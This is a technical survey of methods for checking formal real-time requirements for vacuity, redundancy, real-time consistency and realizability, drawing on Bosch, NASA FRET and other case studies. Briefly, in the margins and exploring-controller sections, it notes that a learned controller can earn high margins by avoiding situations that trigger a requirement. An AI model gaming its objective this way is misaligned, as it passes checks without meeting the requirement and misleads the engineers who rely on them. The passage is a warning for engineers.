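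The solver that Dokhanchi and colleagues used accepts only true-or-false propositions, so their program first has to translate comparisons such as "speed > 100" into propositions. In F[0,10](speed > 100 or F[0,10](speed > 80)), for example, the comparison with 100 is irrelevant because any speed above 100 is also above 80. If the program wrote a for "speed > 100" and b for "speed > 80", the solver would treat a and b as independent and would not detect that the comparison is irrelevant. The program therefore divides the values into ranges that do not overlap. It writes a for speeds above 100 and c for speeds above 80 and up to 100, and replaces "speed > 80" with "a or c". In the worst case, n comparisons produce about 2ⁿ ranges, although n limits on a single signal produce only n + 1. An SMT encoding that keeps the comparisons as arithmetic, like that of Zamponi and colleagues, does not need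 this step.

The test material came from an earlier study of ViSpec, a graphical tool for drawing temporal requirements. Twenty people from a university, with little or no experience of requirements, and ten from industry had used it to formalise ten sentences about cars. Dokhanchi and colleagues ran their program on 87 of the resulting formulas:

| Check | Formulas checked | Formulas that failed |
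|---|---|---|
| Validity | 87 | 5 |
| Redundancy | 82 | 9 |
| Vacuity | 73 | 5 |

19 of the 87 formulas, or 22%, had a fault that a solver could find without knowing what the author meant. The other 68 may still be wrong, since a formula can pass all three checks and express something other than the sentence it was meant to express. The failure rate is also weak evidence about industrial requirements, because most participants were beginners and nobody had reviewed their work.

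The program usually took seconds or minutes. It needed 7 seconds to recognise the tautology above, which a ViSpec user had also produced, and 126 seconds for one of the redundant formulas. Two vacuous formulas took far longer, one about 5 hours and the other 11. Almost all of the 11 hours went into two "unsat" answers that took more than five hours each, so stopping at the first would have halved the time. Vacuous formulas take longer because the solver has to rule out every trace, whereas one example is enough to show that a comparison finds no problem.

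Dokhanchi and colleagues also found a shortcut for formulas whose only temporal operator is G. Removing the time limits makes such a formula stricter, so if the version without limits is satisfiable, the original is too. On eight formulas from the study, solvers for logic without time limits were between 36 and 333 times faster. For these formulas, though, the shortcut can only show that the original is satisfiable. If the stricter version is unsatisfiable, the original may still be satisfiable, so the program has to run the full check.

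### Tests that pass without testing anything

A requirement can pass every check of its formula and still go untested because no test run triggers it. Dokhanchi and colleagues call a trace vacuous if the "if" part of an implication stays false at every step where it could affect the verdict. For R1, these are steps 0 to 60, so a gap that closes at step 63 does not count as a trigger. In nested formulas, the intervals add up, so in G[1,2](F[3,5] b → G[4,6](c → F[0,2] d)), the trigger c matters only from time 5 to time 8. The program computes this interval for each trigger and then runs an ordinary monitor on the trace, which takes little time.

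They tried this on a simulated automatic transmission. A search program called S-TaLiRo generated inputs that might make the transmission violate a requirement, and the check then counted the vacuous traces:

| Requirement | Vacuous traces |
|---|---|
| No shift from gear 2 to gear 1 and back within 2.5 s | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| No shift out of gear 1 within 2.5 s of entering it | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| If engine speed always stays below 4,500, speed cannot exceed 85 within 10 s | 97 of 307 |
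| Speed exceeds 80 within 10 s, and engine speed stays below 4,500 from then on | 1,996 of 2,000 |

In the first row, only 11 of the 2,000 simulations actually test the requirement. The formula in the last row, F[0,10](v ≥ 80 → G[0,30](ω ≤ 4500)), where ω is the engine speed, has an implication where the English sentence has "and". It therefore holds whenever v is below 80 at any moment in the first ten seconds. This is the same mistake as in the survey answer, but here the two halves of the formula refer to different signals, so the formula is not a tautology and the validity check cannot catch it.

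The satisfaction margin does not reveal a vacuous pass, and it can even be larger for a vacuous pass than for a real one. If the gap stays at 50 metres, R1 passes vacuously with a margin of at least 30. In the earlier example, where another car cut in and the controller braked in time, the margin was only 1. A test report sorted by margin would therefore list the vacuous pass first, and a learned controller can get high margins in training by avoiding the situations that trigger the requirement.

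The general definition of vacuity also works for traces, although Dokhanchi and colleagues use only antecedent failure there because of a theorem that seems to rule the general definition out. The theorem states that any trace satisfying a formula with an "or" also satisfies the formula with some comparison replaced by "false", which would mean that the general definition flags every passing trace. The proof is wrong because, under G, different steps can rely on different halves of the "or". The cut-in trace is a counterexample if the car drives at 16 until step 4. R1 holds, but G[0,60](d > 20) fails at step 4, when the gap closes, and G[0,60](F[0,2](v ≤ 10)) fails at step 0, when the car is fast. The general definition would also flag a test in which the car drove slowly throughout and never had to react to the gap.

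### Requirements that disable each other

Post and colleagues look for vacuity between requirements. In their example, one requirement is that an assistance function must not stay off for more than 10 seconds if a button is pressed for more than 5 seconds. Another is that nobody ever presses the button for more than 3 seconds. A system can satisfy both, but the first requirement then has no effect.

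They call a requirement vacuous in a set if the other requirements make it equivalent to a simpler one. To define "simpler", they write each requirement as a forbidden sequence of phases. The first requirement above forbids "button pressed for more than 5 seconds, then assistance off for more than 10". Dropping the second phase gives a simpler and stricter requirement, which forbids pressing the button for more than 5 seconds, whatever happens next. The 3-second rule already forbids that, so the two versions are equivalent and the original is vacuous.

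One algorithm for detecting vacuity turns each requirement into an automaton with clocks that tracks how much of the sequence it forbids has occurred. The algorithm then combines the automata and checks, for each requirement, whether the combination can reach the last stage before a violation. If it cannot, that requirement is vacuous.

Post and colleagues ran the check on more than 200 requirements for ten software components from car projects at Bosch, after engineers had reviewed the requirements by hand. Eight components had no vacuous requirements, and the program ran out of memory on one. In the last, which had 81 requirements, it found that requirement 71 was vacuous. This requirement was that regeneration must begin in less than a millisecond if the accelerator pedal is at 0 and the driver brakes. Requirement 3 gave the pedal's range as "between 0 and 100", but the formalisation required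 it to be strictly greater than 0. The pedal could therefore never be at 0, so even a car that never regenerated would have satisfied requirement 71. More than 60 other requirements separated the two, which may be why the reviewers missed the problem. Finding and fixing it took about half an hour.

The number of requirements was a poor predictor of how hard the check was. The component with 81 requirements produced a combined automaton with 7 locations and took 6 seconds. The component whose check ran out of memory had only 10 requirements, but its automaton had 2,520 locations and 340,326 transitions. Requirements that constrain each other leave fewer combinations to explore, but Post and Hoenicke (2012) note in *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* that sets of such requirements are harder for people to review, so manual and automatic checks may complement each other. Their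 larger Bosch study covered 16 requirement sets. The check found no vacuity in 12 and ran out of memory on three. The only vacuous requirement it found was again the one about the pedal.

Vacuity was also rare in much larger sets. *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, 2019) avoids building the combined automaton by checking whether a program can reach a certain line. They checked ten Bosch sets with 1,833 requirements, the largest containing 701. Nine requirements were vacuous, about 0.5%, and all nine were in the three largest sets. This is compatible with the 20% of Beer and colleagues, who counted formulas that passed vacuously on a new hardware design, because the Bosch check flags a requirement only if every possible implementation satisfies it vacuously, and engineers had already reviewed the requirements several times. Post and Hoenicke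 suspect that reviews remove most vacuities, but no one in these studies checked the requirements before review.

The definition may also partly explain the low count. A requirement of the form "if P holds, then S holds" forbids only one phase, where P is true and S is false. Removing that phase leaves a rule that forbids everything, so in a consistent set such a requirement can never count as vacuous, even if P never occurs. These requirements are common. Post and Hoenicke used this pattern or a response pattern to formalise about two thirds of theirs.

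Noguchi, Sankur and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Real-Time Requirements*, use a definition that avoids this problem: for each requirement, some trace must trigger it without violating any requirement in the set. In their example, a light must switch off after 10 time units, so another requirement that applies once the light has been on for 20 can never trigger. They suggest adding a signal for a button that keeps the light on, and applying the 10-unit limit only when nobody is pressing it. But their definition misses the other way R1 can be vacuous. With a speed limit of 10 throughout, the gap can still close, so R1 passes although it adds nothing. The replacement test with "false" catches both cases.

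A requirement may also trigger only in traces that are bound to fail. A test file for the University of Freiburg's analysis program contains two requirements for a signal a. Once a switches on, one requires it to stay on for less than 5 time units and the other for at least 15, so a can never switch on without eventually violating one of them. The vacuity check doesn't flag them because a can switch on and stay on for a while before the violation, and the algorithm counts that unfinished trace as reaching the last stage. A query over complete traces would flag them. A check for real-time consistency also does, because it looks for unfinished traces that can't continue without a violation.

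### A pair of triggers that cannot coincide

R1 and R2 pass Noguchi and colleagues' vacuity check. In the trace that triggers R1, the gap closes to 18 metres, the car slows to a speed of 9, and no minimum-speed sign applies. In the trace that triggers R2, the sign applies, the car drives at a speed of 16, and the gap stays at 50 metres. Each trace satisfies both requirements, so neither requirement is vacuous.

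Now add the condition that both triggers occur at the same step:

for some t from 0 to 60: m is true at t, and d ≤ 20 at t.

The solver returns "unsat". R2 requires a speed of at least 15 from step t to t + 5, while R1 requires a speed of 10 or less at t, t + 1 or t + 2. Together, they therefore imply that a short gap and a minimum-speed sign never coincide. Nobody wrote that requirement, and the controller cannot enforce it because both signals come from the surroundings.

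R1 and R2 can conflict even when their triggers occur at different steps. If the sign applies at step s, R2 fixes the speed up to step s + 5, so R1 has no free step if the gap closes at any step from s to s + 3. A thorough check therefore also tries different delays between the triggers. Checking only that both triggers can occur in the same trace isn't enough, because the solver can put the sign at the start and the short gap half a minute later.

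A set of n requirements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so checking every pair in the largest Bosch set takes 245,350 queries, before counting delays. Langenfeld and colleagues faced a similar number when checking real-time consistency. They reasoned that most conflicts involve only a few requirements, so they checked the timed requirements in pairs, each pair together with all the requirements that always hold. Checking triggers in pairs has the same limit, because three triggers may be compatible in pairs but not all together, like the earlier rules about braking and steering.

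An alarm from this check shows that the requirements rule out a combination of triggers, but not that the combination can happen. If road authorities never put minimum-speed signs where traffic bunches up, R1 and R2 may be fine as they are. Engineers should then record that sign placement as an assumption about the environment, so that someone can check it.

### Rules that are meant never to fire

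Post and colleagues treat every vacuous requirement as a likely error because they assume that engineers only specify behaviour that should be visible in the finished system. Emergency rules break this assumption. Suppose a battery must never exceed 60 °C, and a second rule disconnects it immediately if it exceeds 80 °C. The first rule makes the second vacuous, but engineers include the second deliberately in case the first fails.

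Deleting the requirement to disconnect the battery above 80 °C would be a mistake. If someone later raises the temperature limit from 60 to 90 °C, the battery can exceed 80 °C without violating the limit, and nothing disconnects it. *Scalable Redundancy Detection for Real-Time Requirements* (Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that redundancy is not always a defect. A regulation may demand a requirement that others already cover, or several customers may each want to see their own. But engineers need to know about the redundancy, or a later change may update one copy and not the other. The paper considers vacuity a defect in general, which fits the pedal error better than the battery requirement.

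Leaving the battery rule in place and ignoring the alarm is also unsafe. Suppose a third rule forbids disconnecting the battery while the car is moving. This rule contradicts the emergency rule when a moving car's battery overheats, but the 60 °C limit hides the conflict because the battery never gets that hot in any trace that satisfies the whole set. Engineers can find the conflict by checking the emergency rules in a separate set that leaves out the limits whose failure they are meant to handle. In that set, the query "above 80 °C and moving at the same step" returns "unsat". Engineers also have to simulate an overheating battery in a separate test, because a test drive should pass the emergency rule vacuously.

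The tools help with this decision but do not make it. Dokhanchi and colleagues' program returns the shorter formula, which shows which part has no effect, and Post and colleagues' program identifies the vacuous requirement. According to Langenfeld and colleagues, a commercial tool, BTC Embedded Platform, lets the user choose a coverage criterion that determines whether it checks for vacuity. Skipping the check avoids unwanted alarms but can hide an error like the one with the pedal.

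None of these studies reports how many vacuity alarms were false. Langenfeld and colleagues' program reported about 310 problems of all kinds, of which Bosch classified 100 as major, but they do not break this figure down by type. The alarms probably took little time to investigate. At half an hour each, the nine vacuous requirements would take less than five hours, whereas formalising the 1,833 requirements at Post and Hoenicke's rate of two to three minutes each would take about 60 to 90 hours.

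## Real-time consistency: can every acceptable beginning be continued?

R1 and R2 cannot both hold when a minimum-speed sign and a short gap coincide. Suppose this happens at step 10, with a gap of 18 metres and a speed of 15. The trace has violated neither requirement so far, because the car is fast enough for R2 and has two more seconds to slow down under R1. But whatever the car does next, it will violate one of them by step 12.

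A trace like this is a dead end, meaning that it has not yet violated any requirement but every continuation will violate at least one. A trace counts as having violated a requirement once no continuation could satisfy that requirement, considered alone. Here, the car can still satisfy either R1 or R2, but not both. A requirement set is real-time inconsistent if it has at least one dead end. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski introduced this property in *rt-Inconsistency* (2011).

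Every real-time consistent set is also consistent, because the empty trace has violated no requirement and so must have a continuation. A consistent set need not be real-time consistent, as R1 and R2 show.

A test file for Ultimate ReqAnalyzer, the University of Freiburg's analysis program, contains a dead end that takes longer to play out. The system has two inputs, a and b, and one output:

- If a is on for at least 10 time units, the output must then stay off for at least 20.
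- If b is on, the output must come on within 5 time units.

The file includes a failure path in which a is on and everything else is off from time 0 to 10. From time 10 to 15, b is on and the output is still off. At time 15 the second rule requires the output to be on, but the first requires it to be off until time 30. The conflict became unavoidable when b came on at time 10, five time units before either rule failed. If b had first come on at time 26, the output could have stayed off until time 30 and then come on, satisfying both rules.

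Testing can easily miss such a fault. Langenfeld and colleagues describe how this may happen when two parts of a program each implement one of the rules and write to the same output. The output then depends on which part runs last, and the system behaves correctly unless the inputs arrive with unlucky timing.

### Searching for a deadlock

Post, Hoenicke and Podelski illustrate their algorithm with a car's infrared lamps. Whenever a diagnostic request is active, the lamps must come on within 10 seconds but stay off for the next 6. Both rules can be met if the request is short, because the lamps can come on between 6 and 10 seconds later. But if the request is active from second 4 to second 10, the first rule requires the lamps to be on by second 14, while the second requires them to stay off until second 16.

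As in the vacuity check, the algorithm turns each requirement into an automaton with clocks and combines the automata. UPPAAL, a program that analyses such automata, then searches the combination for a deadlock. A deadlock is a state in which no time can pass and no move is possible. At second 14, the first automaton's clock shows 10 seconds since the request began, so it can continue only if the lamps come on. The second automaton's clock shows 4 seconds since the request ended, so it can continue only if the lamps stay off. Post and colleagues prove that the combination has a deadlock exactly when the requirements are real-time inconsistent.

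UPPAAL also returns the path to the deadlock. In one path for the lamps, the request lasts too long, and in another, a second request follows too soon. These paths suggest that two rules are missing. A request must last at most 3 seconds, and at least 10 seconds must pass before the next one. Adding both rules removes the conflict, whereas adding requirements can never remove a plain inconsistency.

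The team ran the check on six requirement sets from Bosch car projects. Each set had 9 to 17 requirements and had already been thoroughly reviewed. All six were consistent, but three had dead ends, which the Bosch engineers accepted as errors and repaired. In one set of ten requirements, they deleted two, changed five and added seven. Debugging and fixing took half a day to a day per set. UPPAAL took 37 seconds, 29 minutes and 76 minutes on the three faulty sets, and ran out of memory on the set with 17 requirements.

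In the larger study by Post and Hoenicke, the program gave a result for 14 of the 16 sets and found that seven were real-time inconsistent. It found no outright inconsistent sets and only one vacuous requirement, so real-time inconsistency was by far the most common fault that remained after the reviews. The longest check took 92 minutes.

Repairing a set took up to ten rounds, because the program kept finding another dead end after each fix. In the running example, a first repair might be a rule that the sign never applies while the gap is 20 metres or less. This rule allows a trace in which the gap closes for one second at step 4 and the sign appears at step 5, while the car is still driving at 16. The car must then be at 10 or less by step 6 but at 15 or more until step 10.

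The engineers at Bosch understood the verdicts without training but had trouble reading the paths, and the faults are very hard to debug without them. Post and Hoenicke therefore recommend that many developers write requirements but only a trained requirements engineer run the checks.

### Larger sets

The combined automaton can be very large, so instead of building it, Langenfeld and colleagues write the separate automata as a loop in a program. Each pass through the loop advances all clocks by an arbitrary amount, picks arbitrary new values for the signals and checks whether each automaton in turn allows the change. The program can reach an error line only from a state with no successor. In the lamp example, a state has no successor when the first clock has reached 10 and the second is still below 6. A software verifier then uses SMT solvers to determine whether any run reaches the error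 line.

For a whole requirement set, the condition for having no successor would be exponentially long, which is another reason to check the timed requirements in pairs. About 90% of the conditions for pairs simplify to "false", so the verifier can skip them. The loop still runs every automaton, so a trace that reaches an error line satisfies the whole set up to that point, and the dead end is real. But the program misses dead ends that arise only from three or more timed requirements together.

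On a collection of 65 requirements merged from several sets, the new program finished in 96 seconds, while the older one had produced no result after two and a half hours. The comparison also exposed a false alarm from the older program. One requirement in a small test set was that a signal never comes on, which left an automaton with a single state and no transitions. UPPAAL counted this as a deadlock, although the system could stay in that state forever.

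Langenfeld and colleagues then applied the program to the ten Bosch sets in which they had found nine vacuous requirements:

| Requirements | Pairs with a dead end | Undecided checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 6 | 0 | 48 s |
| 50 | 13 | 0 | 5 min 40 s |
| 53 | 0 | 0 | 1 min 33 s |
| 58 | 13 | 0 | 6 min 21 s |
| 68 | 4 | 1 | 7 min 11 s |
| 100 | 109 | 0 | 3 min 29 s |
| 107 | 38 | 0 | 5 min 9 s |
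| 263 | 73 | 18 | 3 h 59 min |
| 407 | 44 | 0 | 3 h 58 min |
| 701 | 0 | 0 | 4 h 14 min |

These 300 pairs account for nearly all of the roughly 310 problems the program reported, so at least about 90 of the 100 major ones must have been dead ends. The other 210 had not yet been classified, and new requirements had already replaced the ones they concerned. There are probably fewer separate mistakes than faulty pairs, since one badly written requirement can clash with many others. This may be why the set with 100 requirements has 109 faulty pairs.

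Some alarms came from mistakes in translating the requirements into formulas. Nearly 70% of all findings, including typos and questions that arose during formalisation, led to a change in the requirements. The rest led to a correction of the formalisation.

The restriction to pairs may not last. Hauff and colleagues at Freiburg have developed a method they describe as complete, which presumably means it misses no dead ends. *A practical and complete method for detecting rt-inconsistencies in real-time requirements (artefact)* (2026) contains the files needed to repeat their benchmarks.

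### Checking subsets

Checking only some of the requirements can miss dead ends that appear when the rest are added. It can also find dead ends that the full set doesn't have, because another requirement rules out the trace that leads there. Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020) give an example of the second case. A system must respond three or four steps after every request, but it must not respond at steps 5, 6 or 7 after maintenance begins. If a request arrives at step 3, the response is due at step 6 or 7, both of which are forbidden, so the trace is a dead end. A third requirement, that no request arrives during the first five steps of maintenance, rules out this trace.

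The incremental algorithm starts with a subset of two requirements and searches for a dead end. If it finds one, it checks that trace against the whole set, which takes little time. A trace that violates nothing in the whole set is a dead end there too, because extra requirements can only remove continuations. If the trace violates a requirement, the algorithm adds that requirement to the subset and searches again.

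With discrete steps, the search is simpler because it only has to find a trace that has violated nothing so far but for which every possible next step violates something. Extending any dead end for as long as possible without a violation produces such a trace. In the running example, this trace ends at step 11. The query is harder than a consistency query because it checks whether there is a trace such that every next step fails, while a consistency query only checks whether a trace exists.

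Jan Steffen Becker proposed partial consistency, a check that needs less computation and that Jéron and colleagues generalise. It applies to moments when both requirements in a pair could be violated at the next step. If each requirement can avoid violation on its own, there must also be a trace on which neither is violated. If there is no such trace, the pair has a dead end, but a further test is needed to confirm that the whole set has one.

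This check is weak because one good trace is enough to pass it. R1 and R2 pass, for instance, because of the earlier trace in which another car cuts in at step 4 and the speed falls from 16 to 12 to 9. At step 5, R1 would fail if the car stayed above 10, and R2 would fail if a sign appeared while the car was below 15. The car slows down and no sign appears, so both requirements are met and the check passes, even though other traces lead to dead ends.

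Jéron and colleagues compared the methods on six requirement sets for a factory system in which a carriage and a pushing arm move material onto a conveyor belt. On the largest set, with 29 requirements, partial consistency took 138 seconds and the incremental search took 5,311. On another set, partial consistency found nothing, whereas the incremental search found a dead end in 21 seconds. A third method searches to a depth of 40 steps for traces with no acceptable next step. It found as many faults as the incremental search and took 232 seconds on the largest set. It looks like the best compromise for these sets, although it can miss a conflict that takes more than 40 steps to develop.

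### Automatic repair

Noguchi and colleagues used the search for dead ends in a program that repairs requirements. The user marks the conditions and time limits that the program may change, or lets it write a new requirement. An SMT solver proposes values, and the program checks the result for vacuity and dead ends. For each dead end it finds, the program adds a constraint that the next proposal must either forbid the trace that leads to it or allow that trace at least one acceptable next step. If the fixed requirements alone cause the dead end, the proposal must forbid the trace. The solver also favors proposals close to the original wording.

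The researchers tested this on 17 requirement sets with faults they had introduced by hand. The program repaired 16 and ran out of time on the last. Changing an existing requirement took at most 3 minutes 47 seconds, and writing a new one took up to 13 minutes 47 seconds. The program searched for dead ends only up to 30 steps, so a repaired set could still have dead ends longer than that.

The repairs varied in quality. One requirement for a car's indicator is that if the driver holds the lever in its first downward position for at most 3 time units, the lever is back in neutral 5 time units later. When the researchers removed part of the condition that defines "neutral", the program took less than 12 seconds to find a version equivalent to the original. When they deleted the whole requirement and asked for a replacement, the program produced a rule that keeps the lever in its second downward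 position and turns the blinking off every 6 time units. This rule removes the dead ends but is useless, and it fixes the position of a lever that the driver moves.

Adding a rule about the inputs can always make a set of requirements look more consistent, because the requirements then forbid the trace that led to a dead end. Before accepting this repair, someone has to determine whether the controller's environment will obey the rule.

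### Dead ends and realizability

A real-time consistent set may still be impossible to implement, and a set with dead ends may be easy to implement. Realizability asks whether some controller can satisfy the requirements whatever the inputs turn out to be. To see that the two properties are independent, suppose first that a controller sets both the speed v and a signal p, under two rules that apply at every step:

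- p → F[0,2](v ≤ 10)
- p → G[0,5](v ≥ 15)

A controller can comply by never setting p, so the rules are realizable. But if p is ever true, the trace either violates the second rule at once, because the speed is below 15, or is a dead end. The rules are therefore real-time inconsistent. Post and colleagues similarly remark that requirements can be real-time inconsistent even when some system satisfies them without ever getting stuck.

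The opposite case arises with a single rule that requires the current output to equal the next input. Any trace that has obeyed the rule so far can continue, since the next input may match the last output. The rule is therefore real-time consistent, but no controller can guarantee compliance because it would have to predict the input.

A real-time consistency check requires every acceptable beginning to have an acceptable continuation, even if that continuation exists only for some inputs. A realizability check requires the controller to be able to meet the requirements whatever the inputs are, so it allows beginnings with no acceptable continuation if the controller can avoid them. R1 and R2 fail both checks because the sign and the short gap are inputs, and together they can leave the car with no way to meet both requirements.

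Engineers who run only one of the checks will miss some faults. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a case study on a robot that helps people dress, uses the requirements tool FRET to check realizability. A realizability check alone would pass the two rules about p.

### Controllers that learn by exploring

An engineer who notices the conflict between the rules about p can write a controller that never sets it. A controller that learns by trying out commands will probably set p at some point. Suppose it does so at step 10, at a speed of 15. The violation and its penalty come only at step 11 or 12, when the car either drops below 15 or misses the deadline for slowing to 10. The learning algorithm then has to attribute the penalty to setting p rather than to a later command. With longer deadlines, the delay grows and the cause becomes harder to find.

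A safety shield that blocks only immediate violations does not prevent this problem. It lets the controller set p at step 10, which leaves no acceptable command at step 12. Adding the rule "never p" would help, because setting p would then be an immediate violation and the shield would block it at step 10. But the two original rules would become vacuous, so it makes sense to check first whether one of them is wrong.

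When the inputs cause the dead end, the controller can't learn anything useful from the penalty. A simulator that places signs and other cars at random will sometimes combine a minimum-speed sign with a short gap, and the car will then lose points whatever it does. These penalties add noise to training, and the controller may learn from them to prefer whichever violation loses fewer points, even though nobody deliberately chose that preference.

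A requirement set can pass both checks and still be unsafe for a controller that explores. Consider the rule "if p is true, the output now must equal the input at the next step". A controller can comply by never setting p, and every trace that has violated nothing can continue if the next input happens to match. But once an exploring controller sets p, it cannot guarantee compliance, because it must choose the output before it sees the next input. To exclude such cases, the requirements must remain realizable after every trace that has violated nothing so far.

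## Realizability: can a controller comply whatever the inputs?

A realizable requirement set is one that some controller can satisfy whatever the allowed inputs turn out to be. Written out, this condition alternates between "for every" and "for some":

for every input at step 0 there is an output such that, for every input at step 1, there is an output such that …

and so on through the whole trace, without a violation at any step.

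R1 and R2 are consistent but unrealizable, because a minimum-speed sign and a short gap can coincide. They would be unrealizable even for a car that could change its speed instantly.

The order of the quantifiers matters. As Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem point out in *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*, the rule that each output must equal the next input is unrealizable even though every complete input sequence has a matching output sequence. The controller usually sees each step's input before it responds. If it had to respond first, even "the output equals the current input" would be unrealizable.

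*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes a class in which six teams of graduate students wrote requirements for the heating and display software of a microwave oven. All six teams used their requirements to prove three safety properties of the whole oven, but only one team's component requirements could be implemented. Another team required the remaining time to decrease during cooking, and to stay the same while the keypad is enabled and nobody presses a button. These requirements conflict when the keypad is enabled during cooking and no button is pressed. They had still passed a consistency check, because an oven that isn't cooking satisfies both. Likewise, a proof about a system with a learned component shows nothing about the system if it relies on requirements that no network could meet.

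### Removing the states that can fail

Algorithms avoid the infinite chain of quantifiers by working with states. A state records everything about the past that still affects the requirements. It is viable if, for every allowed input, some output violates no requirement and leads to a viable state. This definition is circular, so the algorithm starts with all states and repeatedly removes any state where some allowed input has no compliant output leading to a remaining state. When no more states can be removed, those left form the greatest fixpoint, the largest set that satisfies the definition. The requirements are realizable if this set contains an initial state.

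To try this on R1 and R2, suppose that both apply at every step and that the controller can choose any speed. A state then consists of two numbers. One is how many more steps R2 keeps the speed at 15 or above, from 0 to 5. The other is how many steps the car has left to slow down under R1: one, two, or no deadline at all. That makes 18 states, and the algorithm removes all of them in three rounds:

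| Round | States removed | Input | Why no output works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 states with one step left to slow down | sign | The speed must be at least 15 and at most 10 |
| 2 | 6 states with two steps left | sign | The speed must be at least 15, which leaves one step |
| 3 | 6 states with no deadline | sign and short gap | The speed must be at least 15, which leaves two steps |

No initial state remains, so the set is unrealizable. Reading the table from bottom to top also gives a sequence of inputs that defeats every controller.

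Real-valued signals have infinitely many states, so a formula has to describe the set. Suppose a car can slow by at most 8 metres per second in one step, and its speed must be 10 or below at the next step. The condition is "there is a next speed v′ with v′ ≤ 10 and v′ ≥ v − 8", but the next round needs a condition on the current speed v alone. Quantifier elimination removes v′ and gives the equivalent condition v ≤ 18.

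*Validity-Guided Synthesis of Reactive Systems from Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2017) presents JSyn-vg, an algorithm that repeatedly removes states from a set of candidates. In each round, a solver finds the combinations of state and input for which a compliant output exists. It then finds the states where some allowed input has no compliant output, and the algorithm removes them. Once the set stops shrinking, the solver returns a function that computes a compliant output from the state and the input. This function serves as the controller.

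The final set is also useful when the controller is a neural network. A safety shield that allows only commands that keep the state inside the set always has at least one command available, as long as the inputs satisfy the assumptions.

The algorithm may run forever. Gacek and colleagues give the example of a counter that must decrease by one at every step and never go below zero. No starting value can satisfy this forever, but the algorithm removes only one value per round, first 0, then 1, and so on, so it never finishes. Realizability is undecidable in general when numbers are unbounded. The algorithms always finish for true-or-false signals, but for linear temporal logic the worst-case time is doubly exponential. Some tools therefore use GR(1), a restricted form of this logic with a polynomial-time algorithm.

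### A faster check with false alarms

Gacek and colleagues use a method similar to k-induction, a technique that proves a property for all time from runs of k steps. They check whether there is an initial state from which a controller can respond to any inputs for n steps. They also check whether every compliant run of n steps, from any state, can continue for one more step whatever the input. If both checks pass, the requirements are realizable.

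The first check alternates quantifiers at every step, which makes it too hard for SMT solvers even when n is small. Gacek and colleagues replaced it with a simpler check that every compliant run of n steps from an initial state can continue. This check is much faster and its "realizable" verdicts are still reliable, but it also counts runs that a sensible controller would avoid. For example, a controller can satisfy the two earlier rules about the signal p by never setting it, but the simplified check reports "unrealizable" because it finds a run in which the controller sets p and gets stuck.

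Gacek and colleagues tried the method on 20 component specifications. It found seven unrealizable, and they confirmed all seven by hand. *Towards Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts involving Infinite Theories* (2016) also reports no false alarms and suggests that a user would have to construct one on purpose. But *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, by Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, contains one. For a redundancy monitor from a set of Lockheed Martin challenge problems, k-induction reported "unrealizable" and the fixpoint algorithm reported "realizable". Mavridou and colleagues recommend k-induction for quick "realizable" verdicts and the fixpoint algorithm for reliable "unrealizable" ones.

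A false alarm is still worth reading when the controller learns by exploring, because the controller may well try the run that gets stuck.

### An autopilot, an infusion pump and an aircraft

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers run these checks without writing temporal logic. They write requirements in a restricted form of English and mark each variable as an input or an output. FRET translates the requirements into logic and passes them to the model checkers JKind and Kind 2.

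FRET can first split the requirements into groups that have no outputs in common. Mavridou and colleagues prove that the whole set is realizable exactly when every group is, provided the assumptions concern only the inputs. In their example, 12 requirements for a liquid mixer form six groups, and only one group is unrealizable. In that group, one requirement is that a valve opens when someone presses the start button, and another is that the same valve closes when someone presses the emergency button, but nobody had specified what happens if both buttons are pressed at once.

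For an autopilot with 13 requirements, this method produced three groups, two of them unrealizable. The fixpoint algorithm took 1,524.82 seconds to check the whole set and 6.74 seconds to check the groups. FRET's developers later replaced the program that eliminates quantifiers with the one in the SMT solver Z3, and the time for the whole set fell to 0.6 seconds. How engineers write the requirements also affects checking time. A flight-control computer had only nine requirements, but each was a long list of conditions, and the fixpoint algorithm found no answer in 12 hours. After Mavridou and colleagues split the lists into 79 short requirements, which formed 38 groups, the algorithm took 16 seconds.

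Katis gives two conflicting autopilot requirements in *Requirements elicitation, analysis and verification using FRET and CoCoSim*. Under FSM-006, the autopilot must change from MANEUVER to STANDBY when the pilot is in control and the sensor data is good, and stay there for the next five steps. Under FSM-007, it must change from MANEUVER to TRANSITION within five steps when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. If all three conditions become true while the autopilot is in MANEUVER, FSM-006 keeps it in STANDBY for the whole period in which FSM-007 requires it to reach TRANSITION. R1 and R2 conflict in the same way. The two autopilot requirements are still consistent, because both can be met if the pilot never takes control.

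If the controller had a way to stay out of MANEUVER, it could satisfy both requirements. Gacek and colleagues overlooked a similar possibility when they analysed a pump that gives patients pain medication. One requirement sets the flow to zero in the pump's first two modes. When a serious alarm occurs, another sets it to a low rate that keeps the vein open. They concluded that these two requirements made the whole set unrealizable. FRET's developers later found that a pump can satisfy both by avoiding the first two modes. The conflict also depends on a third requirement, which forces the pump into the second mode for certain inputs. Gacek and colleagues were therefore right that the set is unrealizable, but their explanation left out a requirement that engineers might want to change. In total, FRET found eight minimal sets of conflicting requirements for the pump.

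The developers found the same loophole in their own test. Their 11 requirements for a lift-plus-cruise aircraft, an electric aircraft that hovers on rotors and flies forward on wings, were realizable as a set. To test the check, they deleted the requirement that the aircraft start in hover mode and changed another to require it to fly faster than 30 knots while hovering. They expected the contradiction to make the set unrealizable, but the check passed because the controller sets the mode and could comply by never hovering. When they restored the starting requirement, the set became unrealizable.

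In the version that passed, the aircraft meets its hover requirements only vacuously. A vacuity check over complete traces should catch this, since no trace that satisfies the contradictory rules contains hover mode. It makes sense to run that check even on a realizable set, and to check whether the controller can be made to use each operating mode.

In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues then specified the landing. The aircraft starts at 120 knots, changes its speed by at most 10 knots per step, and must slow to 20 knots before it can rely on its rotors alone. The requirements were unrealizable with a limit of 10 steps and realizable with 11, because the aircraft needs ten steps to slow down and one more to change mode.

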